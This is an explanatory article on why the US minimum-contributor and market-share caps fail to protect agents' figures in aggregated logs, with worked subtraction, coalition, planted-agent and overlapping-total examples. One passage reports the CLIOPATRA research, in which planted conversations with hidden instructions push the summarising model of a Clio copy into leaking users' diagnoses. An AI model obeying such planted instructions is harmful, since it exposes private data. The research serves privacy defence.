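# Recovering individual agents' actions from aggregated logs: why minimum-contributor and market-share caps fail

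## Aggregated logs and the two caps meant to make them safe

An aggregated log is a shared record in which an operator publishes totals, averages or rankings of what several agents did but withholds each agent's own entries. The agents may be firms, or software systems that set prices, place orders or decide how much to produce on a firm's behalf. Each number the operator publishes is a statistic, and the agents whose data go into it are its contributors. Anyone who sees the statistics is a reader. A reader who also contributes is an insider, and starts with an advantage because it already knows its own entry.

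Agents have ordinary reasons to keep such a record. An agent that produced 18 units last week needs the group average to tell whether it alone had a bad week or everyone did. An agent about to sign with a supplier can use the record to judge the terms on offer. Hospitals compare pay and prices through surveys for much the same reasons. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission accepted in their 1990s policy on those surveys that consumers could benefit, because providers could price more competitively and offer pay that attracts good staff, and purchasers could buy with better information.

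A log of individual entries can help sellers keep prices high. Suppose several sellers have an understanding, spoken or not, to do so. Each gains by quietly undercutting the rest, so the understanding lasts only while the others can notice a cut, work out who made it and retaliate, which the log would let them do. US courts have found harm in such exchanges even where nobody proved an agreement on prices. In *United States v. Container Corp. of America*, competitors confirmed to one another, on request, the prices they had charged particular customers. The Supreme Court found that the practice chilled price competition, according to a cartel workshop paper by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Justice Department cites the same case for the point that an exchange likely to affect prices can, in some circumstances, be illegal in itself.

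A pending lawsuit illustrates a log with no aggregation. Workers at US nuclear power plants allege that the plants' operators received twice-yearly reports that let each company see the others' current hourly wages by position, along with planned raises up to six years ahead. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *District Of Maryland Highlights Antitrust Risk In Compensation And Benefits Information Sharing* (2026) describes the complaint, and no court has yet ruled on its merits. The law firm gives other employers the customary advice to share only data that are anonymous, aggregated and old, and to do so through a neutral third party.

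In the United States, two rules of thumb have been the usual tests of whether data is aggregated enough. Under a minimum-contributor rule, the operator publishes a statistic only if it combines data from at least a set number of contributors, typically five. Under a share cap, the operator publishes it only if no contributor supplies more than a set share, typically 25 percent. Each rule blocks an obvious leak. Without a minimum, a total could come from one contributor and reveal its figure, or from two, either of which could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Without a share cap, a total could come almost entirely from one member of a larger group. If one agent produces 96 of 100 units, a reader who takes the total as that agent's output is wrong by only about 4 percent.

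### Statement 6 and its safety zone

Both numbers come from health care. Martínez Jove (2023) recounts in *Navigating the Changing Landscape* that the two agencies issued six policy statements on antitrust in that sector in 1993, expanded them in 1994 and revised them again in August 1996. Statement 6 of the 1996 set covers exchanges of price and cost information. It contains a safety zone, a description of conduct that the agencies said they would not challenge, absent extraordinary circumstances. The statements did not bind the agencies, and stepping outside a safety zone did not in itself break the law. According to Martínez Jove, the agencies designed the zones so that a business would need to consider only a few factors that are relatively easy to apply. That aim partly explains the form of the tests.

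Statement 6 covered written surveys of health-care prices and of the wages, salaries or benefits of health-care staff. For a survey to fall within the safety zone, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission required that:

- a third party manage it, such as a purchaser, a government agency, a consultant, an academic institution or a trade association;
- the participants' information rest on data more than three months old;
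- at least five providers report the data behind each statistic;
- no provider's data make up more than 25 percent of that statistic, on a weighted basis;
- the information be aggregated enough that recipients could not identify the prices or pay of any particular provider.

The agencies put the last three conditions under a single number, which makes them easy to run together, though they work in different ways.

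The five-contributor minimum and the 25 percent cap on any contributor's share apply to "each disseminated statistic". An operator checks each number it wants to publish separately, counting the contributors behind it and computing the largest share. The calculation doesn't take into account the other numbers in the survey, last quarter's edition or the people who will read it.

The identification condition requires that recipients be unable to use any information the survey disseminates to identify a provider's prices. To meet it, an operator has to consider everything it has published so far and what is already known to the recipients, many of whom are providers who took part in the survey.

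The wording does not support treating the two numbers as the definition of "sufficiently aggregated", which would mean that any survey meeting them also met the last condition. The agencies joined the requirements with "and", and in the parallel Statement 5 they gave the aggregation requirement its own "must". Lawyers have also kept it distinct. *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, restates it as a requirement that no participant can discern any other participant's data, which directly addresses insiders.

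On this reading, a survey that passes both caps but still exposes a provider was never inside the safety zone, and the fault lies with anyone who cites the two numbers as if they were the whole rule. But the agencies gave operators little help with the rest of it. Statement 6 has no procedure for checking whether recipients could identify a provider, and it does not specify whether an estimate within a few percent would count as identification. The agencies also did not derive the five or the 25 percent from anything. They said only that the conditions together balance a provider's interest in useful market information against the risk that competitors will use the exchange to signal acceptable prices or wages to one another. A compliance officer will probably rely on the two numerical tests, which are easy to check in a spreadsheet, more than on the open-ended third one.

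Even the share cap is ambiguous, because the agencies did not specify how to weight contributions. For a total, a contributor's share is the fraction of the total it supplied. For an average price weighted by volume, the natural reading is that a firm with 24 percent of the volume has a 24 percent share. But in an unweighted average of five prices, each price counts for one fifth whatever the firm's size, so every such average passes if share means arithmetical weight. The cap is even harder to apply to rankings, because the firm in third place has no obvious share of a ranking.

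Statement 5 covers health-care providers who jointly give purchasers information about their fees. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission allowed purchasers to receive current fees, but anything the competing providers could see had to be more than three months old and meet the same tests of five contributors, 25 percent and sufficient aggregation. The same figure could therefore be harmless for a purchaser to see but risky for a competitor to see, and neither cap takes account of who sees it.

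For exchanges outside the safety zone, the agencies said they would ask whether the anticompetitive effect outweighed the justification. They warned that exchanges of future prices or future pay were very likely to fail this test. If an exchange led to an agreement on prices or wages, they would treat that agreement as unlawful per se, without any inquiry into its effects. Providers in doubt could ask the agencies for an opinion and expect a reply within 90 days of supplying the necessary information.

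### Spread, withdrawal and the wait for a replacement

On its face, Statement 6 applied only to health care. Danks, O'Toole and Stephen (2026), in *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage*, trace how the agencies carried its framework into their advice to other industries, through the April 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, a December 2014 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) post and the October 2016 joint guidance for human-resources staff. In the 2014 post, the FTC told companies in general that exchanges with competitors had to be "reasonable" and that they should ask whether they had adequate safeguards.

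The law firm Hunton's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors* reports that companies in all sectors of the economy relied on the safety zones, and that both agencies cited them for any exchange that competitors might contemplate. Trade associations were natural users because the agencies had named them among the third parties suited to run a survey. In July 2026, an antitrust specialist answering the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), a questionnaire on what new guidelines should cover, recalled relying on Statement 6 for nearly three decades and across many industries. The specialist had relied on it more than on the 2000 guidelines, which seemed less clear on the subject.

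People who borrow these rules tend to favour the two numbers over the conditions around them. Anyone can apply a minimum of five contributors and a maximum share of 25 percent to any table of figures. The three-month delay is harder to carry over, because a weekly log for pricing or purchasing agents would lose much of its purpose if the operator held the data back for a quarter. The identification condition is also harder, because someone has to judge each time whether it is met.

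Both agencies withdrew the statements in 2023. On 3 February, the Justice Department withdrew the 1993 and 1996 versions and a related 2011 statement, and called them "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. The FTC followed on 14 July. Hogan Lovells objected that the FTC had not explained what was out of date and had not replaced the statements, and named real estate, advertising, meatpacking and transportation among the industries that would be affected.

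The Justice Department gave a technical reason. According to Hunton's summary of a speech by a senior department official, competitors now have the information and tools to strip the anonymity from raw data, and can use algorithms to reverse engineer their rivals' pricing strategies. Danks and colleagues quote department leaders making a similar point about how algorithms have changed the competitive value of different types of data. Better tools surely make the problem worse, but some of the simplest ways to recover a figure need only subtraction. A hospital administrator could do that in 1996, so if the two caps fail against subtraction, they were weak from the start.

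Withdrawing the statements did not make aggregated surveys illegal. The statements were never law, and courts still decide whether an exchange harms competition, though Hogan Lovells points out that judges often found the statements informative and may take note of their withdrawal. Numerical caps are also still used. The Justice Department's May 2026 settlement with Agri Stats, which compiles benchmarking reports for meat processors, includes two, set at three entities and 70 percent, among several other restrictions.

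New guidance has been under consideration since 23 February 2026, when the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into what should replace the collaboration guidelines of 2000, which they had also withdrawn, in December 2024. They asked specifically about algorithmic pricing and about information and data sharing, and took comments until 24 April. Lawyers saw room for a broad revision. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* listed health-care markets among the areas the agencies might cover, and Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* said the agencies would probably revisit safety zones, which the business community wanted back.

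There were early signs that fixed numbers might not return. Danks and colleagues note that, within days of announcing the inquiry, the Justice Department told a federal court in a case about frozen potato products that judges must examine the precise features of each exchange. Several specialists on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel asked for bright-line rules or the return of safety zones, but one who favoured a safe harbour thought the agencies could do without a set number of competitors or a set age for the data if they gave firms usable standards.

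In the autumn much of the public argument moved to a related question, whether AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The Justice Department was also weighing guidance on that subject, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), dated 17 November, most contributors opposed a formal exemption, and many were still asking the agencies for guidance. A week later Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reviewed the agencies' recent actions and listed no new guidelines on collaboration or information exchange. On 4 December the newest guidance that Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney cited was the agencies' human resources guidance, updated in January 2025.

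No replacement for Statement 6 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Law-firm bulletins mention none, and while their silence is usually weak evidence, it is fairly good evidence here because new federal guidelines on information exchange are the kind of news these bulletins exist to announce. The two caps survive as custom, without the agencies' promise behind them. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports a Justice Department official's advice that companies should know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. That advice is closer to the old identification condition than to either cap.

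### Five agents and a total of 100

A small example is enough to test the caps. Five agents, A to E, make the same product. In one week they produce 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16 units, and the operator of their log publishes the total, 100. A sixth agent, F, produces 20 units that week. If the operator also counts F, the total is 120.

| Agent | Output (hidden) | Share of the total for A to E (100) | Share of the total for A to F (120) |
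|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24% | 20.0% |
| B | 22 | 22% | 18.3% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 16.7% |
| D | 18 | 18% | 15.0% |
| E | 16 | 16% | 13.3% |
| F | 20 | not included | 16.7% |

Both totals pass, with at least five contributors each and largest shares of 24 and 20 percent. A weekly log like this would not have qualified for the old safety zone, because its data are too recent and Statement 6 covered prices and pay but did not mention output. The example ignores those conditions and applies only the two caps, as would someone who borrowed just the numbers from the safety zone.

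The caps themselves reveal information about the largest contributor. If *n* agents contribute to a total *T*, the largest contribution is at least the average, *T*/*n*, and the share cap limits it to *T*/4. A reader who knows that five agents contributed to a total of 100 units and that the operator enforces the cap can therefore conclude that the largest contributor produced between 20 and 25 units. If the reader also knows that this contributor is A, guessing the midpoint, 22.5 units, gives an error of 1.5 units, or about 6 percent of A's true output. With six contributors and a total of 120 units, the range is wider, from 20 to 30 units.

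The same arithmetic explains why the share cap needs a minimum of five contributors. Four contributors can meet a 25 percent cap only if each supplies exactly a quarter, so anyone who knows the total can work out every contributor's figure. Five is the smallest number that lets the shares vary, though only a little.

The rules set a maximum share for each contributor but no minimum. Outputs of 25, 25, 25, 24 and 1 also add up to 100 and pass, even though for most purposes that total has only four contributors.

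Exact recovery means working out one contributor's true figure, such as establishing that D produced 18 units. Approximate recovery means narrowing the figure to a range or an estimate close enough to use, such as between 17 and 19 units for D. How close it must be depends on the reader's purpose. A rival deciding how much capacity to build can use a rougher estimate than one trying to detect a small increase in D's output.

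Either kind has to beat a very simple guess. A stranger who sees the total of 100 and knows that five agents contributed can divide and guess 20 for each. That guess is off by 4 units for A and E, off by 2 units for B and D, and correct for C. The correct guess for C is not recovery, because the stranger cannot tell that it is correct for C.

Readers improve on that guess with information that the caps don't account for. Some of it is the reader's own data. B, for example, knows that 22 of the 100 units are its own. Some comes from overlapping statistics, which cover almost the same agents, as the totals of 100 and 120 do, or almost the same dates. The rest is outside data, such as a public filing, a customer's invoice or common knowledge about the size of a rival's plant, which a reader can use to identify the agent behind an entry or to set a limit on a figure. An operator who checks only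 that there are at least five contributors and no share above 25 percent uses none of this information, so the result is the same whether the reader is an insider or a stranger and whether the log holds one total or forty.

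## Subtracting one's own contribution, alone or with others

Agent A produced 24 units. When the operator publishes the total of 100, an outsider learns only that total, but A can subtract its own output and learn that its four rivals produced 76 units between them.

We can conclude only that B produced at most 76 units from the 76 alone, since no agent can produce a negative amount. B actually produced 22, so this upper limit is too high by 54 units, or 245 percent. The limit would be much closer to B's output if C, D and E had produced very little.

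Statistical offices face the same problem whenever a company that answered a survey reads the published results. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) collects the tests that European offices apply. The relevant chapter is *Magnitude tabular data*, credited to sdcTools, the project that publishes the handbook and its accompanying software.

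### Two tests from official statistics

Write *T* for the total and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for the contributions, from the largest down. Under the (*n*, *k*) dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the *n* largest contributors together supply more than *k* percent of it:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > (*k*/100) · *T*

Dominance rules commonly set *n* at two or three contributors and *k* at 60 to 80 percent, according to *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola, 2018). The 25 percent share cap is also a dominance rule, with *n* = 1 and *k* = 25.

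The p-percent rule, which the US Census Bureau used for its 1992 economic census, deals directly with insiders. A total is unsafe if

*T* − x₁ − x₂ < (*p*/100) · x₁

The left side is the error the second-largest contributor makes when it estimates the largest contribution, x₁, by subtracting its own, x₂, from the total. The estimate, *T* − x₂, is too high by everyone else's combined contribution, *T* − x₁ − x₂. If that error is small relative to x₁, the estimate is too accurate and the office withholds the total. This one check covers every lone insider because any other pairing of insider and target produces a larger relative error.

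In the worked example, the pair to check is B estimating A's output. B subtracts its own 22 from 100 and gets 78, while A's true output is 24. The estimate is too high by 54 units, or 225 percent of A's output, so the total of 100 passes for any *p* up to 225. Offices set *p* much lower. By the conversion that sdcTools recommends, an office that used to limit the two largest contributors to 80 percent of the total would set *p* at 25, and one that used 95 percent would set it at about 5.

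Some offices have traditionally combined a minimum number of contributors with a cap on the largest single share, as the antitrust rules do. sdcTools calls that combination inadequate. In its example, the cap is 90 percent, the total is 100,000, and the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Both are far below the cap, yet the second company can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that the first contributed at most 51,000, which is 2 percent above the true figure.

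### What the two caps guarantee

That example cannot arise with a cap as low as 25 percent. The two largest contributors each supply at most a quarter of the total, so the others together supply at least half, which is at least twice the largest contribution. The insider's estimate is therefore always at least 200 percent too high.

This result follows from the share cap alone and doesn't depend on the minimum of five contributors. For a cap at any share *s* below one half, the same steps give a guaranteed error of (1 − 2*s*)/*s*. The error is 100 percent for a cap of one third and 50 percent for a cap of 40 percent, and it falls to zero as the cap approaches one half. A limit of 70 percent on any one contributor, the number in the Agri Stats settlement, gives no protection on its own against this kind of subtraction. Outputs of 60, 39 and 1 would satisfy both that limit and a minimum of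 three contributors, but the second firm could subtract its own 39 from the total and estimate the first firm's output at 61.

The guarantee weakens when insiders pool their figures and subtract them all from the total. Two insiders and their target supply at most three quarters of the total, so at least a quarter belongs to others, and the guaranteed minimum error falls to 100 percent. With three insiders, the four contributions could make up almost the whole total, so the caps guarantee no minimum error. In the earlier group with outputs of 25, 25, 25, 24 and 1, three agents with 25, 25 and 24 subtract 74 and estimate the remaining large agent's output at 26, which is 4 percent too high. With five contributors, four insiders always recover the fifth figure exactly.

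| Insiders who pool | Guaranteed error under the two caps | Their ceiling for A (true output 24) | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 200% | 78 | 225% |
| B and C | at least 100% | 58 | 142% |
| B, C and D | none | 40 | 67% |
| B, C, D and E | none | 24 | exact |

An operator who fears that three insiders might pool their figures should set the minimum at five contributors, because that leaves at least one besides the target and the three cannot be sure of an exact figure. sdcTools advises against minimums above three in most cases because a statistical office cannot know how large a pool to expect. If 99 of 100 companies publish their accounts, anyone can subtract the sum of those 99 from the total to find the last company's figure. Preventing this with a minimum would mean withholding every total with fewer than 101 contributors, which no office wants to do.

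For official surveys, sdcTools describes a coalition of companies as rather theoretical and treats it as more likely that one financial adviser happens to work for three of them. Coalitions deserve more weight in a log that competitors share, because four sellers who suspect a fifth of undercutting them have an obvious reason to pool their figures. A company that runs pricing or purchasing software for several agents is in much the same position as the adviser, since it routinely sees their data.

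### Why the average is more revealing than the ceiling

The p-percent rule measures the error of only one estimate, the ceiling. By that measure, the caps protect against a lone insider far better than a statistical office would require, but the ceiling is a poor estimate and A has no reason to use it. A can instead divide the 76 units by the four agents who produced them and guess 19 for each.

| Target | True output | Error of the ceiling, 76 | Error of the average, 19 |
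|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22 | 245% | 14% |
| C | 20 | 280% | 5% |
| D | 18 | 322% | 6% |
| E | 16 | 375% | 19% |

The gap arises because the p-percent rule assumes that the insider knows nothing about the remaining contributors' outputs except that they aren't negative. The rule is a special case, with *q* set to 100, of the more general (*p*, *q*) rule, which statisticians use for an insider who can already estimate the combined output of those contributors to within *q* percent. An agent that has competed with four others for a year knows more than that. Even a rough belief that the others are all about the same size is enough to produce the 19.

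The caps help make that belief true. If five agents contribute and none has more than 25 percent, the three largest supply at most 75 of every 100 units. The other two supply at least 25, so the larger of them supplies at least 12.5. Four of the five agents therefore each produce between 12.5 and 25 units. Only the smallest can be far from the rest, and the average can be badly wrong for that agent. In the group with outputs of 25, 25, 25, 24 and 1, the first agent would guess 18.75 for each of the others, which is almost 19 times the smallest agent's output.

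Merola shows that the dominance rule and the p-percent rule both rest on the assumption that the reader guesses the highest possible value. He works out alternative rules for readers who guess the midpoint of a range, which are stricter in some cases and looser in others. He also cites another statistician's view that a total with equal contributions should never count as risky, since nobody dominates it. That makes sense if the reader guesses the highest possible value, but when all contributions are equal, the average is everyone's exact figure. Merola leaves out rules for guessing single contributions, partly because, he says, they would often be very strict. A rule against publishing averages that are close to the individual contributions would indeed block most averages of similar firms.

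Many official statisticians would reply that A has not uncovered anything about B. The US federal primer *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* distinguishes attribute disclosure, in which a reader can learn or closely estimate a particular firm's data from a published figure, from inferential disclosure, in which a reader confidently infers something from the statistical properties of the data. Some agencies don't worry about inferential disclosure, since letting people draw inferences is a main purpose of publishing statistics and such inferences are often inaccurate for individuals.

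The worked example partly supports them. A stranger's guess of 20 and A's guess of 19 are both off by 2 units on average across B, C, D and E. Subtracting its own output makes A's guess more accurate for D and E but less accurate for B and C, and A cannot tell for which agents it improved. Most of the accuracy comes from the similarity of the agents, which helps a stranger without subtracting anything.

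The gain is clearer when agents pool what they know. A and B together know that C, D and E produced 54 units, so they guess 18 for each and are off by 1.3 units on average, compared with 2 for the stranger. If C joins them, they guess 17 each for D and E and are off by 1 unit on each, compared with an average of 3 for the stranger.

The two estimates differ more in accuracy for prices, because competitors' prices usually differ by much less than their outputs. Suppose five agents charge 9.80, 9.90, 10.00, 10.10 and 10.20 dollars and the operator publishes the plain average, 10.00. The agent charging 10.10 can work out that the other four prices add up to 39.90. As a ceiling for the highest price, that total is 291 percent too high, so the statistic passes any p-percent rule in use. The average of the four is 9.975, about 2 percent below the true 10.20. That may or may not be close enough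 to catch a price cut, but the test does not measure it.

### Counts and ranks

Publishing averages instead of totals does not prevent this, because a reader who knows the number of contributors can multiply the average by that number to get the total. For example, an average of 20 across five contributors means a total of 100. Operators often publish the number of contributors to show that they respect the minimum.

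Withholding the number of contributors prevents exact recovery. Merola notes that even with two contributors, neither can work out the other's figure if it doesn't know that there are only two. But withholding the number barely affects an insider's estimate of the others' average. If the published average is *m* and there are *n* contributors, the average of the others is *m* + (*m* − own figure)/(*n* − 1). For A, with a published average of 20 and its own output of 24, the others' average is 18.7 if there are four contributors, 19 if there are five and 19.2 if there are six.

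Readers can infer more when the operator also publishes a ranking. Many shared records include one, if only so that each participant can see where it stands. Suppose the operator publishes the total of 100 and the order of the five agents, and everyone knows that it enforces the two caps. A reader can then work out a range for each agent. For example, B, which produced 22 units, can infer from the ranking that A produced more than 22 and from the cap that A produced at most 25.

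| Agent | True output | Range open to a stranger | Range open to A | Range open to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 20 to 25 | (own) | 22 to 25 |
| B | 22 | 18.8 to 25 | 19 to 24 | (own) |
| C | 20 | 16.7 to 25 | 17.3 to 24 | 17.7 to 22 |
| D | 18 | 12.5 to 25 | 14 to 24 | 15.5 to 22 |
| E | 16 | 0 to 20 | 4 to 19 | 9 to 18.7 |

If B takes the midpoint of its range for A, it guesses 23.5 units and is wrong by half a unit, or 2 percent. The p-percent rule gave an error of 225 percent for the same pair of agents. B can make this guess without the full table, as long as it knows that A came first and B second.

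Part of this accuracy comes from the cap itself. Without it, B could only have placed A's output between 22 and 78 units. sdcTools considers it essential to keep the parameters of such rules confidential so that readers cannot use them as extra information, but the antitrust agencies published theirs in guidance.

### Tractor sales in small territories

The European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) is an early decision in which a competition authority took subtraction seriously. It concerned a data exchange among eight manufacturers and importers of farm tractors, which had run since at least November 1975. The Agricultural Engineers Association, a British trade association, managed the exchange. A computer bureau compiled the figures, mostly from the forms that dealers filled in to register new tractors with the Department of Transport.

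Members could order reports on total industry sales, split by horsepower, by periods as short as a week and by areas as small as a postcode sector. They could also see each other's sales by name in similar detail, and most of the decision concerns those named figures. The Commission found that sharing the named figures removed the uncertainty that keeps a few large suppliers competing, and it prohibited sharing them in that form.

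It objected to the totals only when they became too small. Around 20,000 tractors were sold in the United Kingdom each year, and the members had built their dealer territories out of 8,250 postcode areas, an average of between two and three tractors per area per year before any split by month or horsepower. There were also few sellers. Four companies held about 80 percent of the market, the smaller ones did not sell everywhere, and in some territories and horsepower classes only two or three suppliers competed.

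Every member also received its own sales for the same areas. The Commission reasoned that a member who compared these with the area totals could identify a competitor's exact sales, "either directly or by deduction". With two suppliers in a territory, subtraction gives the rival's figure. With more suppliers, it can still work when sales are very low. If a postcode sector had two new tractors in a month and the member had sold both, it knew that every rival had sold none.

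The association knew of the problem long before the investigation. Its policy outline of January 1979 barred members from obtaining detailed information, directly or by deduction, on the products of companies outside the group. In November of that year, the members agreed that industry totals by horsepower were not sensitive if they covered a quarter or a year for the whole country or a large region. However, members could order reports that were much more detailed than this.

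The Commission would accept industry totals, even for postcode sectors, if each report covered at least ten tractors sold. Below that number, it saw a high risk that a total would reveal individual sales. It gave no calculation for the threshold and documented no case in which a member had used a total to work out individual sales.

The minimum of ten applies to tractors rather than contributors, so it doesn't stop a supplier from subtracting its own sales from the total. Suppose two suppliers sell twelve tractors in a territory, and one of them sells seven. The total can be reported, and that supplier then knows the other sold five. A minimum of five contributors would have blocked this total, as it would have blocked the categories with only two contributors in Agri Stats's meat reports. But the national tractor totals would have met both US caps before Fiat bought Ford's tractor business,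 because there were more than five suppliers and the four largest each had between 15 and 25 percent of the market.

### Contributors that are not independent

The analysis so far assumes that five contributors are five separate parties, each keeping its own contribution secret. This is usually a fair assumption for companies, but not always. sdcTools warns that the three largest contributors to a regional total may be branches of one company, and tells offices to add up each company's contributions before applying any rule.

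Software agents make this much more common, because one company can run as many as it likes. Suppose a single company operates A, C and E. The group still has five agents, the largest with a 24 percent share, but they belong to only three companies, and one company produces 60 of the 100 units. That company already has the data that a coalition would have to pool. It subtracts 60, knows that B and D share 40, and guesses 20 for each, which is 9 percent too low for B and 11 percent too high for D. If it also ran B, it would know D's output exactly. The company's own total is also less safe. B can subtract its own 22 units and conclude that the company produced at most 78, which is only 30 percent too high. The caps were supposed to ensure that such an estimate would be at least 200 percent too high.

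Agents with different owners may still run on the same model. If B's owner can run that model on inputs close to those its rivals face, it can estimate what their agents did without seeing their data. Suppose C, D and E are copies of B's own agent, and B's owner can predict their combined output of 54 units to within 5 percent, or 2.7 units, so that *q* is 5 in the (*p*, *q*) rule. Subtracting B's 22 units and the predicted amount from the total of 100 gives A's output to within 2.7 units, an error of no more than about 11 percent. In general, the caps ensure that the remaining contributors together supply at least twice as much as the largest one, so the protected margin is 2*q* percent. That is 10 percent when *q* is 5, compared with the earlier 200 percent when *q* is 100.

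How small *q* gets depends on what else the agents have in common. Two copies of a model with different costs, customers and instructions may behave quite differently, and then B's owner would learn little more from running a copy than from the plain average. The danger is greatest when the agents follow a vendor's default settings and react to public information such as posted prices. In this example, A uses a different model from the other three, but this doesn't protect it, because their predictability exposes its output.

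### Planted contributors

A reader can also create the other contributors. Suppose the operator publishes a separate total for each product line, and D is the only agent in one of them, with 18 units. The operator leaves that total out of the log because the line has fewer than the minimum of five contributors. The reader then registers four agents in the same line and has each report 20 units. The line now has five contributors and a total of 98 units, and no agent's share exceeds 20.4 percent, so the operator publishes the total. The reader subtracts its own 80 units and is left with D's 18.

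It didn't need to know D's output beforehand, because four equal reports of 13.5 units or more would have satisfied the share cap. With four planted agents, the operator publishes the total only if somebody else is in that line, so publication itself reveals that another agent is present. A reader who can add and withdraw agents can also compare releases from different dates.

Computer scientists call the general problem a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studied peer-to-peer networks, where spreading work over many participants gives protection only if one participant can't pose as many. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions he considered extreme and unrealistic. A log's operator could be that authority, but requiring a minimum number of contributors has little value if the operator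 lets anyone register an agent without checking who is behind it.

Researchers have tried this on statistics about AI use. Anthropic studies how people use its Claude models with a system called Clio, recently renamed Anthropic Insights. Clio groups similar conversations, has a language model write a short summary of each group, and drops groups below a minimum size, for example 50 conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and attacked it with planted conversations. Their attacker knows a user's age, gender and one medical symptom and wants to learn the diagnosis.

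The attacker adds one fewer than the minimum number of conversations, all resembling the target's. If the target's conversation is placed in the same group, the group reaches the minimum and its summary appears. Otherwise the system drops the group. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions meant to make the language model repeat the target's details in the summary.

With Claude models running the copy, the strongest version of the attack found the right disease for 39 of 100 invented patients, compared with 22 for a language model that guessed from the known facts alone. With Qwen models, from another developer, it was right for 81. A more cautious version, using Claude models, answered only when a summary named a disease. It answered for 17 patients and was right every time.

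Larger datasets protected the targets better. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the attacker five symptoms and used Claude models, the cautious attack worked on 26 percent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. The real system handles far more conversations. The targets were synthetic, and the main tests left out Clio's final step, in which a model checks summaries for private details. They tested that check separately and found it unreliable.

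Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring countermeasures such as better filtering and restricted access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage, and published summaries from it. It also commissioned an outside audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider people who plant conversations, and argue that the system's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough of them.

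The experiment's method of using the minimum against the target also works on a log of prices or output. The hidden instructions were needed only because Clio publishes text; with a published total, the reader just has to subtract. Planting entries is harder in one respect, since the reader would have to produce real goods if the operator checks reported output against invoices or deliveries. For price quotes or search queries, the operator may have nothing to check.

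### Agents, operators or owners

The minimum in the copy of Clio counted conversations, so one person could supply nearly all of them. A rule that counts agents has the same weakness, because one person could run nearly all of the agents. Applying the numbers in Statement 6 to software agents is also a misreading, because its minimum was five providers, meaning businesses.

Counting owners fixes the most obvious cases by treating A, C and E as one contributor when one company owns them. It also protects the figure a rival most wants, usually the company's total. But it misses a vendor that operates agents for several independent owners. If one vendor runs B, C, D and E for four different companies, the log has five owners, and the vendor can still subtract those four agents' output from the total to get A's exactly.

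Counting operators catches that vendor but misses a company that hires a different operator for each of its agents and receives reports from all of them. Merging every pair of agents with a common owner or operator would cover both cases, but it would sometimes be too cautious. If A and B share an owner and B and C share an operator, all three would count as one contributor even though nobody knows all three figures.

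Agents should probably be counted differently for the share cap and for subtraction. For the share cap, the log's operator should add up each owner's agents, since the owner is the business whose figure needs protection. For subtraction, the operator should, for each party that will read the log, remove everything that party already knows and look at what is left. This is the p-percent rule applied to actual readers instead of an imagined second-largest contributor. The operator would need to know who owns each agent, who runs it and who sees its data, and contributors may be unwilling or unable to say.

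Counting models instead of agents as contributors would be too strict. If most agents in a market ran on two or three models, there would be only two or three contributors and the operator could publish nothing, even where the agents' private inputs made them hard to predict. Lowering *q* in the (*p*, *q*) rule is a better way to account for predictability, though somebody would have to measure it by running the model and comparing its choices with the agents' actual choices.

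## Comparing overlapping totals from the same date

An outsider working alone can recover an agent's exact output if the operator publishes two totals that cover almost the same agents. Recovering it from a single total that passes both caps can take four cooperating insiders.

Suppose agents A to E work in the northern region and F works in the south. For the same week, the operator publishes a total of 120 units for all six agents and 100 units for the north. Anyone who sees both totals and knows that F is the only agent outside the north can subtract to find that F produced 20 units, without contributing to the log or planting agents in it.

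Both totals pass both caps. The operator would refuse to publish a total for the south, because F is the only contributor there, but readers can calculate it by subtracting one published total from the other.

Publishing averages doesn't help, since readers can convert them back into totals. Leaving out two agents instead of one only partly fixes the problem, because the difference between the totals is then the pair's combined output, and either agent can subtract its own output to find the other's.

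Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018), in *Diffix-Birch*, describe the same attack on a database that refuses to answer questions about four or fewer people. In their example, a university department has 33 men and one woman. The user asks for the sum of everyone's salaries and the sum of the men's salaries, then subtracts to get the woman's salary. The earliest description they found dates from 1972, two decades before the antitrust agencies issued their first health-care statements. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how a user could add irrelevant records to a query that was too small until the database answered it, and then subtract the contribution of those records.

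### Six totals that reveal every agent

Refusing to publish any total that differs from an earlier one by a single agent is too weak a check against this attack. Suppose the operator never publishes the total of 120 but publishes all six totals that leave out one agent.

| Published total | Agent left out | Contributors | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | A | 5 | 22.9% (B) |
| 98 | B | 5 | 24.5% (A) |
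| 100 | C | 5 | 24.0% (A) |
| 102 | D | 5 | 23.5% (A) |
| 104 | E | 5 | 23.1% (A) |
| 100 | F | 5 | 24.0% (A) |

All six totals pass both caps. They also pass the operator's extra check, because any two totals each include one agent that the other omits. For example, subtracting 96 from 98 shows only that A produced 2 more units than B.

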